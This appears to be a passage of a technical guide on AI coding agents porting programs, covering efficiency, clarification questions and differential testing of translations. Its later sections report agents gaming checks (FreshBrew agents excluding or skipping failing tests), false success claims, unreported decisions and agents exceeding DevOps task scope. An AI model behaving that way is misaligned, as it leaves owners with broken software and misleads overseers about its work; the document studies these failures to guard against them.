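An agent can preserve the order of the invoicing script's customers by keeping them in a plain Rust list and searching it from the start for each order line. The invoices will match the old ones exactly, and with 200 customers the port is fast. With 200,000 customers and two million order lines, it makes about 100,000 comparisons per line, or 200 billion in all. At a billion comparisons a second, that takes more than three minutes, while Python's dictionary does the same lookups in about a second. If the owner asked for Rust because the script was too slow, comparing the outputs won't reveal that the port has failed at its only purpose.

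*TRACE* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a model translated an algorithm for the greatest common divisor into slow Python code. The original repeatedly halves numbers inside a loop, but the model moved the halving outside it. On small inputs, the slow translation and a good one both took about 0.02 seconds. On two numbers above two billion, the slow one took 11.20 seconds and the good one still took 0.02.

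Gong and colleagues tested 28 models on 1,000 translations between C++, Java and Python. Of the correct results, 23.5% used more than twice the time or memory of the best translation of the same code. Often the model had chosen a counterpart in the target language that behaves correctly but does more work. For example, Java's `HashMap` became C++'s `map`, which keeps its entries sorted, even though C++ has a faster unsorted table. Asking for efficient code helped only a little, and the most accurate model, a version of Claude 4, was average for speed.

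The 23.5% figure is probably too high for ordinary ports, because Gong and colleagues kept only tasks on which translations differed in speed or memory. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. But *Bridging Functional Correctness and Runtime Efficiency Gaps in LLM-Based Code Translation* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a later model, whose translations from C to Python generally ran slower than human-written Python programs.

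A slower port is sometimes fine. Wang and Sengupta estimate that their Python version takes three to five times as long to start as a compiled Rust program, and it uses about 30 MB of memory where 10 to 15 MB would be typical. But it starts in 54 milliseconds, and each call to the language model takes one to ten seconds, so nobody will notice the difference unless a script starts the program thousands of times.

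### Security and error messages

Moving from C to Rust doesn't always get rid of memory bugs, though many teams move for that reason. Chen and colleagues ran four translation tools on 116 small C programs, each with a known memory bug. Of the 464 results, 413 compiled after a language model had repaired what it could. The original bug was gone from 236 of these and remained in 177. The tools had also introduced 77 new bugs.

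One of the tools, which relied on a language model, removed the bug in 109 of 116 programs. Another, which rewrites a pointer only when it can establish that the change is safe, removed 4 bugs in 105 programs. These are artificial test programs, so the rates are weak evidence about real software, but they are a good reason not to treat a translation into Rust as proof of safety.

Some of the removed bugs had become panics. Panics are usually safer than corrupted memory, but if a malformed request stops a whole server, an attacker can keep it offline by sending more of these requests. A panic can also cause undefined behaviour if it passes from Rust code into the C code that called it, and such panics account for 46 of the 77 new bugs.

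Lost error messages are harder to notice, because tests often check only that the program rejects bad input. Suppose an order has no price. The old script stops with "Order 4711 has no price", and the port stops with "called `Option::unwrap()` on a `None` value". Both report failure to the operating system, but a clerk who could have corrected the order after reading the old message now has to call a programmer.

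### What the reason for the port should change

Each of the common reasons for a port requires one change and puts something else at risk:

| Reason for the port | What must change | What is easily lost |
|---|---|---|
| The program is too slow | Running time on full-size data | Memory use, the order of results |
| It has memory bugs | The bugs themselves | Helpful errors, if panics replace them |
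| Nobody can maintain the old code | Structure and readability | Rules hidden in the old structure |
| The old platform is closing | Every dependency on that platform | Stored data, scheduled jobs |
| Releases take too long | Build time | Behaviour that only some platforms have |

The agent should write the required change into the equivalence contract with a number. For the invoicing script, that might be "last December's orders in under ten seconds, on the owner's computer". Properties unrelated to the reason for the port need only a loose limit, such as no more than twice the old memory use. If the owner gives no reason, the agent can apply such limits to everything, but it should still read her old cache file before deciding that she can do without it.

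## When to ask, when to assume, and what to ask

Even after studying the request, its setting and the code, an agent will sometimes be unsure whether the owner wants to keep something the old program does. It can decide for her and carry on, or ask her a clarification question, which is one that settles an unclear or missing requirement. A question takes up her time and may delay the port, so it is worth asking only if the answer could prevent a mistake that would cause her more trouble than the question would.

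### What an answer is worth

Suppose the agent can either keep a property of the old program or drop it. Whether it should ask first depends on four numbers:

- p is the probability that the owner wants the property, which the agent estimates from the request and its setting.
- D is the loss if the agent drops the property and she wanted it.
- K is the loss if the agent keeps the property and she didn't want it.
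- c is the cost of asking.

Dropping the property without asking is a mistake with probability p, so the expected loss is pD. Keeping it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)K. An agent that can't ask should choose whichever loss is smaller. A completely reliable answer would remove that loss too, so the agent should ask when

min(pD, (1 − p)K) > c

Property (g), the omission of refund lines from the invoices, can serve as an example, with invented figures and losses measured in hours of people's time. The agent estimates a probability of p = 0.7 that the omission is deliberate. If it is deliberate and the agent adds the refund lines, some customers would be credited twice, which takes D = 10 hours to sort out. If it is a mistake and the agent leaves the lines out, customers would be overcharged, but the agent will report the omission before the first live run,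 so fixing it takes only K = 2 hours.

The expected loss is 0.7 × 10 = 7 hours from dropping the omission and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 hours from keeping it, so an answer is worth 0.6 hours. If the owner needs half an hour to find out (c = 0.5), the agent should ask. If she needs an hour (c = 1), it should keep the omission and report it.

A rough estimate of p is enough. With these values of D and K, the agent should ask if p is between 0.05 and 0.75 when asking takes half an hour. If asking takes an hour, the range shrinks to 0.1 to 0.5. An answer is worth most, about 1.7 hours, when p is 1/6, because keeping and dropping then have the same expected loss. At p = 0.5 it is worth only one hour, although the agent is more uncertain about what the owner wants.

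This way of valuing an answer, known as the value of information, comes from decision theory. *Value of Information* (2026) traces it to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. In 1999 Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, applied similar reasoning to software assistants. His LookOut program read a user's emails, estimated how likely the user was to want a meeting scheduled, and compared the expected results of doing nothing, asking and going ahead. *Value of Information* applies the idea to agents based on language models. At each turn, the agent estimates the net value of every question it could ask. It asks the question with the highest net value, or stops asking if none has a positive net value.

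An answer can tell an agent something new about the user without helping it make a decision. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers wouldn't help the agent choose, but asking for the latest acceptable arrival time could.

Huang and colleagues define a question's value as the improvement over letting the agent continue, since it might have guessed correctly or asked later anyway. To measure this, they ran the same task from the same point with and without the question. A small model trained on these comparisons scored 63.7% on travel-planning tasks, against 50.5% for the best alternative method. When they guided the training by how much each answer would reveal instead of how much it would help, scores were lower in all six settings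 they compared. The users were simulated, and none of the tasks involved porting software.

### Unsure owners, reversible choices and grouped questions

The rule above assumes that the owner knows the answer. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that she knows, and that she will say so if she doesn't. A question about refunds is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 hours, which is less than the half hour it takes.

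It is worse if she guesses. Suppose she always gives an answer and is right nine times out of ten. If she calls the omission a bug, the probability that it was deliberate is still

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.07 / 0.34 = 0.21

Dropping the omission then has an expected loss of 2.1 hours and keeping it 1.6 hours, so the agent would do better to keep it whichever answer the owner gives. Asking her helps only if she is right more than 92% of the time. In practice, an agent can hardly ask the owner and then ignore her reply, so it should ask her to check with the accounts department, where somebody knows the answer.

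Questions are also worth less when mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose the port has a setting for refunds, and a clerk checks every draft invoice before it goes out. Wrongly keeping the omission might then take half an hour to fix instead of two, and an answer would be worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 hours, so the agent can choose without asking. But a reversible choice is safe only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If customers overpaid for a year before anyone noticed, K might be 20 hours, and an answer would be worth 6 hours.

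Several small questions can be worth asking together even if none is worth asking separately, because the interruption accounts for much of the time a question takes. Suppose each message takes 0.4 hours of the owner's time, plus 0.1 hours for each question in it. A single question worth 0.3 hours isn't worth asking, because it takes 0.5. Five such questions in one message are worth 1.5 hours and take 0.9. Each question still has to be worth more than the 0.1 hours it adds.

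One answer can also settle several questions. If the owner says that no other program reads the script's output, the agent knows more about whether to preserve the escaped letters in the JSON export, the column widths in the table and the order of customers. The agent should therefore ask first whether other programs read the output.

### How often agents ask

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested coding agents on DevOps work, which means building, releasing and running software. Each of the 69 tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, had 32 wordings, which varied in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents worked without anyone approving their actions.

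The agents asked more often as the object became harder to identify, but vaguer intentions had a less regular effect. With Claude Code running on the small model Haiku 4.5, 30.2% of runs ended in a question when the intention was clearest, 33.9% and 63.1% at the next two levels, and 49.6% when it was vaguest. Ji and colleagues explain that a missing object suggests an obvious question, such as which of four branches to delete, while a very vague request gives the agent nothing definite to ask about.

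The same agent asked only slightly more often when a mistake would affect shared or live systems (47.1% of runs) than when it would stay contained (42.0%), although the value-of-information rule calls for more questions when the possible loss is larger. When agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than the task required in 55.8 to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent.

Some of the variation came from the software around the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, another program for running coding agents. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more explicit way to ask. They tested only five combinations of model and program, mostly with small models, so the exact rates will differ for today's strongest agents.

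In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents notice missing information. They had a model shorten 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified by removing details, then gave agents either the full or the shortened version. Another model played the user and answered questions using the full report. When the instructions said only that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the shortened reports, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked none on 81%. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 that questions were critical to success cut its figure to 18%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under either instruction.

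When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required models to ask questions, every model fixed significantly more bugs than it had without them, up to 74% more. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. These models are old, and the simulated user was probably more cooperative than a real one. But the results suggest that agents often fail to ask even when they could make good use of the answer.

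*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) used one agent to look for missing information and another to write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and similarly shortened bug reports, the two agents solved 69.4% of the tasks, while a single agent solved 61.2%. The pair asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in about 500,000 sessions with real users, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped work most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Of the interruptions by users, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that Claude Code had often carried on without something the user knew.

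Claude itself sorted these sessions into categories. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Some stops may come from product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it starts. The figures therefore show that deployed agents ask more when the work is harder, but not that they ask the right questions.

### Why a port may prompt too few questions

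Agents seem to ask most readily when they can see that information is missing, and in a port little is visibly missing. An agent that runs the invoicing script on a refund line learns exactly how the script handles it and may consider the matter settled. It can easily mistake knowing what the old program does for knowing what the owner wants.

This is an inference, since none of these studies tested ports. It may be wrong, because ports are often complex and Claude Code asks more on complex tasks. Many unasked questions would also do no harm, because copying the old behaviour is usually right. A researcher could test the idea by giving agents the same invoicing rules, once as a running script and once as a written description, and counting how many agents asked about refunds in each case.

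*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns the agents in its experiments that existing source behaviour is "evidence, not proof" of what the client wants from the new software.

### Which questions help

More questions don't necessarily lead to better code. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a small model that only writes clarification questions, and tested it on 250 bug reports with details removed. A separate coding agent received the answers and tried to fix the bug:

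| Source of questions | Questions per report | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| None, but with the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5, with a difference of only three bugs, while asking 41% fewer questions. Its training rewarded questions that a user could probably answer and that covered the kinds of information most closely linked to success. Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate was 24.4%, barely better than with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think unanswerable questions do harm because they fill the coding agent's instructions with useless text.

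Users could generally answer questions about things they can see or do, such as which version of Python they have or what an error message says. They could rarely say in what order the program's internal parts run. Even CLARITI asked answerable questions only 37% of the time. But a question counted as answerable only if the full bug report contained the answer, and a real user may know things the report leaves out.

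The owner of the invoicing script can say who reads the summary table, but probably not which Rust data structure should hold the customers. The agent also shouldn't ask her anything it can find out by running the script. In the earlier Ambig-SWE tests, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 got roughly as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder got from six.

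#### Questions that change the program

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, found a way to check whether an answer would make any difference to the program. Their system works as follows:

1. A model lists possible questions about the request, each with two plausible answers.
2. It removes questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second.
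4. It runs all six programs on at least seven shared inputs. For each group, a result counts only if at least two of the three programs agree, which reduces the effect of coding mistakes.
5. It keeps the question if the two groups give different results on at least one input.

The system then asks one question at a time and drops any that earlier answers have settled. Fang and colleagues tested it on 499 programming tasks, 419 of which had missing requirements, with a limit of five questions per task. Averaged over four models, 45.4% of its questions matched one on the benchmark's list of necessary questions, and they covered 38.0% of that list. For Edwards and Schuster's method, the best alternative overall, the corresponding figures were 33.0% and 23.6%.

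Without any of these methods, GPT-5.5 asked good questions but too few. Of its questions, 59.3% were on the list, but they covered only 15.1% of the list.

Better questions improved the finished programs only slightly. With CONTRA, 64.6% of GPT-5.5's programs and 57.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's passed all the tests, 0.6 and 1.2 points more than with the best alternatives. These were short programming problems, where writing six extra programs per question takes little compute. For a large port, an agent could write two versions of only the function the question is about. Even if they agree on every input it tries, the question may still matter for some other input.

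#### Questions before coding

Li and colleagues based SWE-Clar on 100 real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000 to the freelancer. The agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client for as long as it liked, and then built the software without further help. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed every acceptance test on 67 of the 100 jobs. For two cheaper models, the researchers also measured what the conversation contributed:

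| Jobs passed | No contact with the client | After asking questions | With all requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Questions helped a lot, but the agents stopped asking too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 33.6 to 53.7% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. The agents were building new software, so they had no complete working program to consult. Questions would probably help less with a port, because the existing program already supplies most of the requirements.

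The timing of questions also mattered. When the same two models could alternate between asking and coding, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 26% of the jobs instead of 49%, and GLM-5.3 Flash 13% instead of 39%. Li and colleagues suggest that late answers kept changing decisions the agents had already built on, and that the agents confused old assumptions with new requirements. Stronger models may cope better with late answers, but an agent has good reason to ask its main questions before coding.

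#### What simulated users leave out

The simulated client in SWE-Clar had the complete requirements, and another model checked each reply before the agent saw it. The checker sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and about 300 of those 561 were wrong. A real owner has no complete list of requirements and nobody to check her answers. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) used an even simpler simulated user, a fixed script of replies, and counted how many turns each agent needed for each missing fact. Of eleven agents, the best needed about 1.5 turns and the slowest 2.4.

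The number of turns is only a rough measure of c, the burden on the person answering. Real users, unlike simulated ones, may get tired, answer only the first of three questions, or say yes to make the messages stop. According to Anthropic figures that Ji and colleagues cite, Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Many of those requests are surely harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything may not read an important one.

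### Asking about the invoicing script

Applied to five properties of a port of the invoicing script, again with invented figures in hours, the rule gives three questions:

| Property | p | D | K | Expected loss if dropped | Expected loss if kept | What to do if a question costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Ties round to the even cent | 0.95 | 5 | 0.1 | 4.75 | 0.005 | Keep |
| (b) Customers stay in their original order | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | Keep |
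| (f) The old script can still use the cache file | 0.2 | 10 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.2 | Ask |
| (g) Invoices leave out refunds | 0.7 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 0.6 | Ask |
| Code keeps the Python structure | 0.3 | 8 | 8 | 2.4 | 5.6 | Ask |

The agent doesn't know whether the owner cares about the order of customers, but it keeps the order without asking because doing so takes almost no work. Most quirks are like this. The most valuable question is about code structure, which doesn't affect the invoices but would be hard to change later. The owner may have no opinion about it, so the agent should ask who will maintain the program and whether that person knows the Python version. For the cache file, it should ask whether the old script will keep running alongside the new one.

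The agent should send these questions after it has explored the old script and before it starts translating. It should include the refund question, even though that one could wait until just before the first live run, because it is interrupting the owner anyway and she may need time to reach the accounts department.

#### A poor question and a good one

A poor question about refunds would be:

> Should the port preserve the existing handling of negative-quantity line items?

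The owner may not know that the order file records refunds as negative quantities, or what the existing handling is. "Yes" sounds safe, so she will probably say yes, and the agent will have learned nothing. A good question is longer but easier to answer:

> Last year's order files contain 41 refund lines worth €6,300, and the current script leaves all of them off the invoices. For example, one customer bought three lamps for €120 and returned one. The script invoiced €120, but a version that counted refunds would invoice €80. Does the accounts department pay refunds separately? If you aren't sure, could you check with them? Until you reply, I'll keep the current behaviour and won't send any real invoices.

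The lamp order is an input on which two candidate ports differ. The agent can find such an input by writing both versions of the function, running them on last year's orders, and picking the simplest order where the totals differ. The owner can then judge two amounts of money without having to understand a programming rule. If both versions give the same total for every order, the question probably matters less, although a refund could still happen in the future even if last year had none.

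In this question, the agent also asks for a fact about the business and keeps the programming decision for itself. It offers a default, which should be the option with the smaller expected loss, in this case keeping the omission. People often accept a default without much thought, so the agent shouldn't offer one that would do serious harm if the owner agreed without reading the message.

#### When nobody answers

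If the owner doesn't reply, the agent should use the default for anything easy to undo. It can translate the script, keep the refund rule in one clearly marked function, and test the port on copies of old orders. If new questions come up, it can choose a default for each and save the questions for its next message.

The agent shouldn't treat silence as permission for a step nobody can undo, such as sending invoices to customers or deleting the old cache file. It should finish everything else and leave the live run switched off.

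It should also list the choices it made for her, because agents often leave them out of their reports. Fang and colleagues built a Claude Code plugin that looks for such choices after the work is done. On 40 small programming tasks, the plugin reported 262 decisions, 116 of which were missing from the agent's own account. A reader needs to know what the request left open, what the agent did, and what it could have done instead. Without the plugin, only 2.9% of the decisions that the agent reported came with all three. With the plugin, the figure was 46.3%.

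For the refunds, that entry might read: "You didn't say whether invoices should include refunds. The port leaves them out, as the old script does. Including them would have reduced last year's invoices by €6,300."

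## Checking the port against the chosen target

Once the owner has answered the agent's questions, or the agent has settled on defaults, someone has to check that the port preserves what it should. The usual method is differential testing, which means running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their behavior. The oracle is whatever is used to determine whether an output is correct, and in a port it is usually the old program. The judge is the software that runs both versions and reports the differences.

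The agent's own report can't replace a judge, as the false claims of success in T2J-Bench showed. Reading the new code isn't reliable either. In the experiments behind assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, agents received a finished refactoring of real TypeScript code and the log of the session that had supposedly written it. The experimenters had removed one behavioural check from the new code. When the code had only moved to new files, with old and new side by side in the log, the agents restored the check in all 36 sessions. After a rewrite of 2,782 lines, they restored it in 8 of 74 and often declared the work complete.

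They also succeeded in all 11 sessions on a rewrite that kept each old check as one matching rule. Reading therefore seems to work when each old check has a visible counterpart, although the experiments didn't isolate that cause. A redesign like Krieger's has few such counterparts, so its developers depend more on running both versions.

### Writing down the target and its exceptions

The agent should write down the equivalence contract and the permitted exceptions before it sees any results from the port, so that it is less likely to excuse failed comparisons by adding exceptions later.

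Each exception should specify what the port does instead. The Python invoicing script reads the quantity "1_2" as 12, and the agent has decided that the port will reject it. The judge should expect a rejection for that one line and compare everything else as usual. If it skips every order file that contains an underscore, it will miss any wrong totals in those files.

### Building a judge and testing it

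For the invoicing script, the judge can make two clean folders with the same order file, cache and clock setting, and run one version in each. It then compares everything the contract covers, using the contract's rules.

The judge is a program too, so it may have bugs. One way to test it is to compare the old script with itself. Every case should pass if the judge has controlled things like the time of day. Another is to replace the port with a program that does nothing, which should fail every case. ProgramBench checks its tests in both ways. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks modeled on ProgramBench, adds controls for duplicated tests, among other things. If 40 of 50 tests check the same easy feature, a port with only that feature working will score 80%.

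Neither test shows whether the judge can detect a small mistake. Mutation testing does. The tester takes a port that passes, plants one fault in it, runs the judge, removes the fault and repeats this with another. For the invoicing script, some useful faults would be:

| Planted fault | Input that should expose it |
|---|---|
| Round half cents up | A total of 10.125 |
| Sort customers by name | Several customers who aren't in alphabetical order |
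| Treat an unreadable quantity as zero | A quantity of "twelve" |
| Put refunds on the invoice | An order with a refund line |
| Report success after an error | A missing order file |

If the check misses a fault, either no test input triggers it or the judge doesn't compare the output it affects. For instance, a judge that compares only files will miss a wrong exit code.

Some planted faults don't change the program's behavior, and the tester should leave them out of the count. For example, replacing `quantity > 0` with `quantity >= 1` has no effect when every quantity is a whole number. If the tester plants 40 faults, 3 of them change nothing, and the judge catches 33 of the other 37, the detection rate is 89%. The four missed faults are more useful than the percentage because each one shows where to add an input or a comparison.

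The faults should also resemble the mistakes that ports contain. Mutation testing tools typically swap operators or change a number by one. In the VB6 study, the agent mostly left out whole rules, so the tester should delete some rules as well.

### A re-test of eleven C-to-Rust translators

Researchers who build automatic translators seldom test the checks they use to measure success. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) surveyed 34 systems that use language models to translate C into Rust. Each system has a reported success rate based on its own automatic check. Only Heimdall's developers reported testing their check on translations they knew to be wrong. Six teams reported results on held-out inputs, which the system hadn't used while repairing its translations.

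Hassnain re-tested the ports from all eleven teams that had released both the original C and their own Rust in runnable form. Fixed scripts generated the inputs, such as extreme numbers, empty files, binary data and pairs of command-line options. The judge ran the C and the Rust on each input and compared every output.

Hassnain counted a difference between the C and the Rust only if the C had no undefined behaviour on that input. The C had to pass checks by two tools that detect memory errors and undefined behaviour, under two compilers, and give the same result at three levels of optimisation. Hassnain then traced each difference to its cause in the Rust and counted differences with the same cause as one defect.

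All eleven teams had released defective translations. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 of the roughly 1,000 translations tested. Of these, 93 were wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. In another 12, the Rust code followed a bug fix or a recorded output instead of the C code. The remaining defect involved a bit shift of a negative number.

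The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126 defective translations, including 56 that failed on ordinary inputs:

| System | Defective translations accepted | How the check missed them |
|---|---|---|
| VERT | 48 | As released, it never compared the programs on an input that exposed the fault |
| ACTOR | 26 | The tests didn't include the inputs that exposed the faults, such as oddly formatted numbers |
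| SACTOR | 5 | Four faults needed inputs the tests didn't use, and one test printed a failure but reported success |
| C2SaferRust | 3 | In one case, the test looked only at the exit status and the error message |
| His2Trans | 2 | The tests for one library never called a function that was wrong |
| RustMap | 1 | A recovery tool repaired the output before the comparison |
| AdaTrans | 1 | No test used the value 1, which made the program crash |

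For 81 of the 86, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that would have exposed the defect. For three of the other five, it had run such an input but compared only part of the result.

One of VERT's translations shows how a check can look strict but test nothing. The C function calculates the nth hexagonal number, n(2n − 1), which is 15 for n = 3, while the Rust version calculates n² and returns 9. VERT's records list this translation as having passed both a fuzzer and a model checker, a tool that examines every input within set limits. But the model-checking program never reached the line that compares the two results. Even if it had, its limits allowed only n = 0 and n = 1, where both formulas give the same answer.

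Running more inputs doesn't help if they are all alike. The developers of another system, Syzygy, reported that their translated compression program had passed a million random inputs of between 10 and 10 million characters. None was empty, so the tests missed a difference in how the two programs handle an empty file. The original C program writes a valid final block, while the Rust translation writes nothing.

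Property (c) of the invoicing script also appears in these results. About half of the 57 defects in ACTOR's translations involve reading numbers, because C's input functions accept a number with a leading space, such as " 12", and Rust's standard conversion rejects it.

The fuzzer in a system called FLOURINE compared complete outputs on the right inputs, and it rejected every defective file that Hassnain found there. FLOURINE's developers had released those files anyway, among 20 that the fuzzer had rejected, because they published the first attempts instead of the accepted versions. An agent should deliver exactly the version that passed the check, and run the check again after any last-minute tidying.

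The true number of defects is probably higher than 160, because the new judges missed some of the bugs that Hassnain planted to test them. The share they caught ranged from 20% for C2SaferRust to 91% for a system called PtrTrans. Many of the bugs missed in C2SaferRust were in code that none of the inputs reached.

The findings also depend on some judgement. An AI assistant sorted the differences into defects. Hassnain labelled 12 of them without seeing the assistant's labels, and the two disagreed on whether to count 2 of the 12. Hassnain also added three of the five rules for excluding differences after seeing the cases they covered. Those three rules removed only 3 of 180 candidates, and the paper identifies them, so readers can decide whether they agree.

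The eleven systems are the ones whose developers released runnable code, not a random sample, and some rely on models from 2024, so their error rates don't describe a current agent. But most of the failures in the table come from how people built the checks, such as comparisons that never run, and a better translator wouldn't fix those.

### Twelve defects that may be improvements

It is less clear that anything went wrong in the 12 cases where the Rust followed a bug fix or a recorded output. In one, from a text library that His2Trans translated, the Rust is correct and the C is not. Others come from AdaTrans, which translates solutions to programming puzzles and repairs each translation until it produces the stored answers for that puzzle. For 7 of the 100 puzzles that Hassnain tested, the C program doesn't produce the stored answers. Three of the nine defective translations followed those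 answers instead of the C.

The Rust version would please a user who wants the puzzle solved, but a user with ten years of results from the C program, or with other software that corrects for its mistake, would call it broken. Hassnain counts all 12 as defects because the systems' developers claimed to preserve the C code's behaviour. That is the right way to test the claim, and excluding these 12 would still leave 148 defects.

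Even a user who likes the correction could complain that nobody mentioned it. She may find out only when two reports disagree, and then spend a day working out which is right. An agent should list the change as a divergence, note that the new result is probably better, and let the owner choose.

AdaTrans's stored answers are also a reason to rerun the old program before using recorded outputs to judge a port.

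### Protecting the tests from the agent

An agent that can edit the tests can pass them by deleting the ones that fail. In *FreshBrew*, May, Misra and colleagues (2025) asked agents to upgrade 228 open-source projects that worked with version 8 of the Java language but not with version 17. An upgrade counted as a success if the project compiled, passed its original tests, and kept its test coverage within five percentage points of the old figure. Coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, and it falls if an agent deletes a failing test or the code being tested.

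May and colleagues chose the limit by examining 50 attempts. Legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points. All drops of more than 5 points came from reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the measure without doing the task.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed the tests on 63.2% of projects but met all three conditions on only 52.3%. About one in six of its apparent successes therefore failed the coverage rule, compared with one in four for o3-mini.

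In one project, the agent changed the build settings to exclude the two tests that failed. In another, it added code that made a test skip itself on newer versions of Java. In a third, the part of the program that tracks shipments couldn't start, but other code caught the error and logged it, so the test still passed. The third agent may not have been cheating when it accepted the pass and ignored the log, but its upgrade was just as broken as the others.

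Newer models have replaced the ones in this study. The coverage rule was also incomplete, since May and colleagues found many cases of reward hacking below the five-point limit. Coverage measures which lines run, not which results the tests check, so it stays the same if an agent weakens a test from "the total is 10.12" to "the total is a number".

Some tests need to change during a port, so banning all changes to them would go too far. The test that the agent disabled on newer Java relied on an internal detail of Java 8 that the language's specification never included, so somebody had to rewrite it. A sensible arrangement is to keep the judge and its test files where the agent can't change them, and to let the agent propose changes to tests, with reasons, for a person or a separate agent to approve.

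### Inputs the agent hasn't seen

An agent typically repairs a port until it passes, so the port will look good on the inputs used for those repairs. For the invoicing script, somebody could give the agent last year's orders from January to August and hold back September to December for the final comparison. If that comparison reveals a fault and the agent fixes it, those four months are no longer unseen, and the next check needs new orders.

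The number of held-out cases limits what a clean result can show. If the port gets a share p of invoices wrong, the probability that n randomly chosen invoices all match is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the port gets 0.3% of invoices wrong, the chance that 1,000 test invoices all match is about 5%. So 1,000 matches in a row are good evidence that the port gets fewer than about 3 invoices in 1,000 wrong. In general, after n matches in a row, the limit is about 3/n. A company that sends 10,000 invoices a year could still send about 30 wrong ones. The calculation assumes that future orders resemble the tested ones, so the judge needs unusual inputs as well as typical ones.

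Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, describe a way to search for unusual inputs automatically. They work at American Express and developed it for moving COBOL programs to Java. A conventional translation program, not a language model, writes the Java. The check then works as follows:

1. Stand-ins replace the databases and other outside systems, so that both versions can run on ordinary computers.
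2. Six search methods look for inputs, and replies from the stand-ins, that reach new branches. A branch is one possible outcome of a condition in the code. One method tries every pair of values, for example, and another favours values that have opened new branches before.
3. When two rounds find nothing new, an AI agent proposes a change that opens a blocked path, such as forcing a particular reply from the database. The system makes the same change in both versions.
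4. The system keeps the change only if it reaches new branches and both versions still behave the same.

The system decides whether the two versions behave the same by comparing which blocks of code ran, the sequence of outside operations, and the final values of the variables. The AI agent can suggest changes, but it does not decide whether the versions match.

The largest of three test programs had 4,114 lines. Searching for inputs reached 110 of its 142 named blocks, and the forced changes raised that to 135. The tests covered 91.9% of its branches, and the Java matched the COBOL in all 166 cases. On a 924-line program, the tests covered 74.0% of the branches.

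The 166 matches are weaker evidence than they seem because the system had already used these inputs for repairs. Whenever a case differed, the AI agent proposed a correction to the translation program or to the stand-ins. The stand-ins may also behave differently from a real mainframe. Ferenczi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can miss differences in intermediate values and floating-point rounding, and they don't consider the tests sufficient for approving a migration. The method is most useful for reaching code that recorded orders never trigger, such as the handling of a file that ends too early.

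### Live traffic and Anthropic's Messages API

Real users send combinations of inputs that no tester thinks of. With shadow traffic, the old version continues to serve users while the new one receives a copy of each request, and the judge compares their answers. The new version must not cause side effects, such as charging a customer's card a second time.

Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) is about a live service of this kind. Customers' programs and Anthropic's own apps reach Claude mainly through the Messages API. Its traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026, and the company wanted to replace the Python code with Rust to reduce the computing needed per request. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026), getting that code ready for customers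 took months more. The finished version uses about 70% less processor time per request.

Anthropic explains the delay by comparing the work with a sudoku, which is hard to solve but easy to check. The same is true of porting a program with thorough tests, such as Bun. In a live service, checking the port can be harder than writing it, because customers rely on quirks that no test covers, and nobody has a complete definition of correct behaviour. Anthropic therefore used the existing Python version as the standard for correct behaviour.

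A port of a live service could pass nearly all its tests and still answer most real requests differently from the old version. A single difference that appears in most responses, such as a missing field, is enough to cause this, even if the rest of the port's behaviour is correct. A team in this position would learn more by grouping the mismatches by cause, as Hassnain did, than by watching the match rate.

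A high pass rate also means little if the tests contain weakened assertions. For example, a test that should require a particular error message might accept any error.

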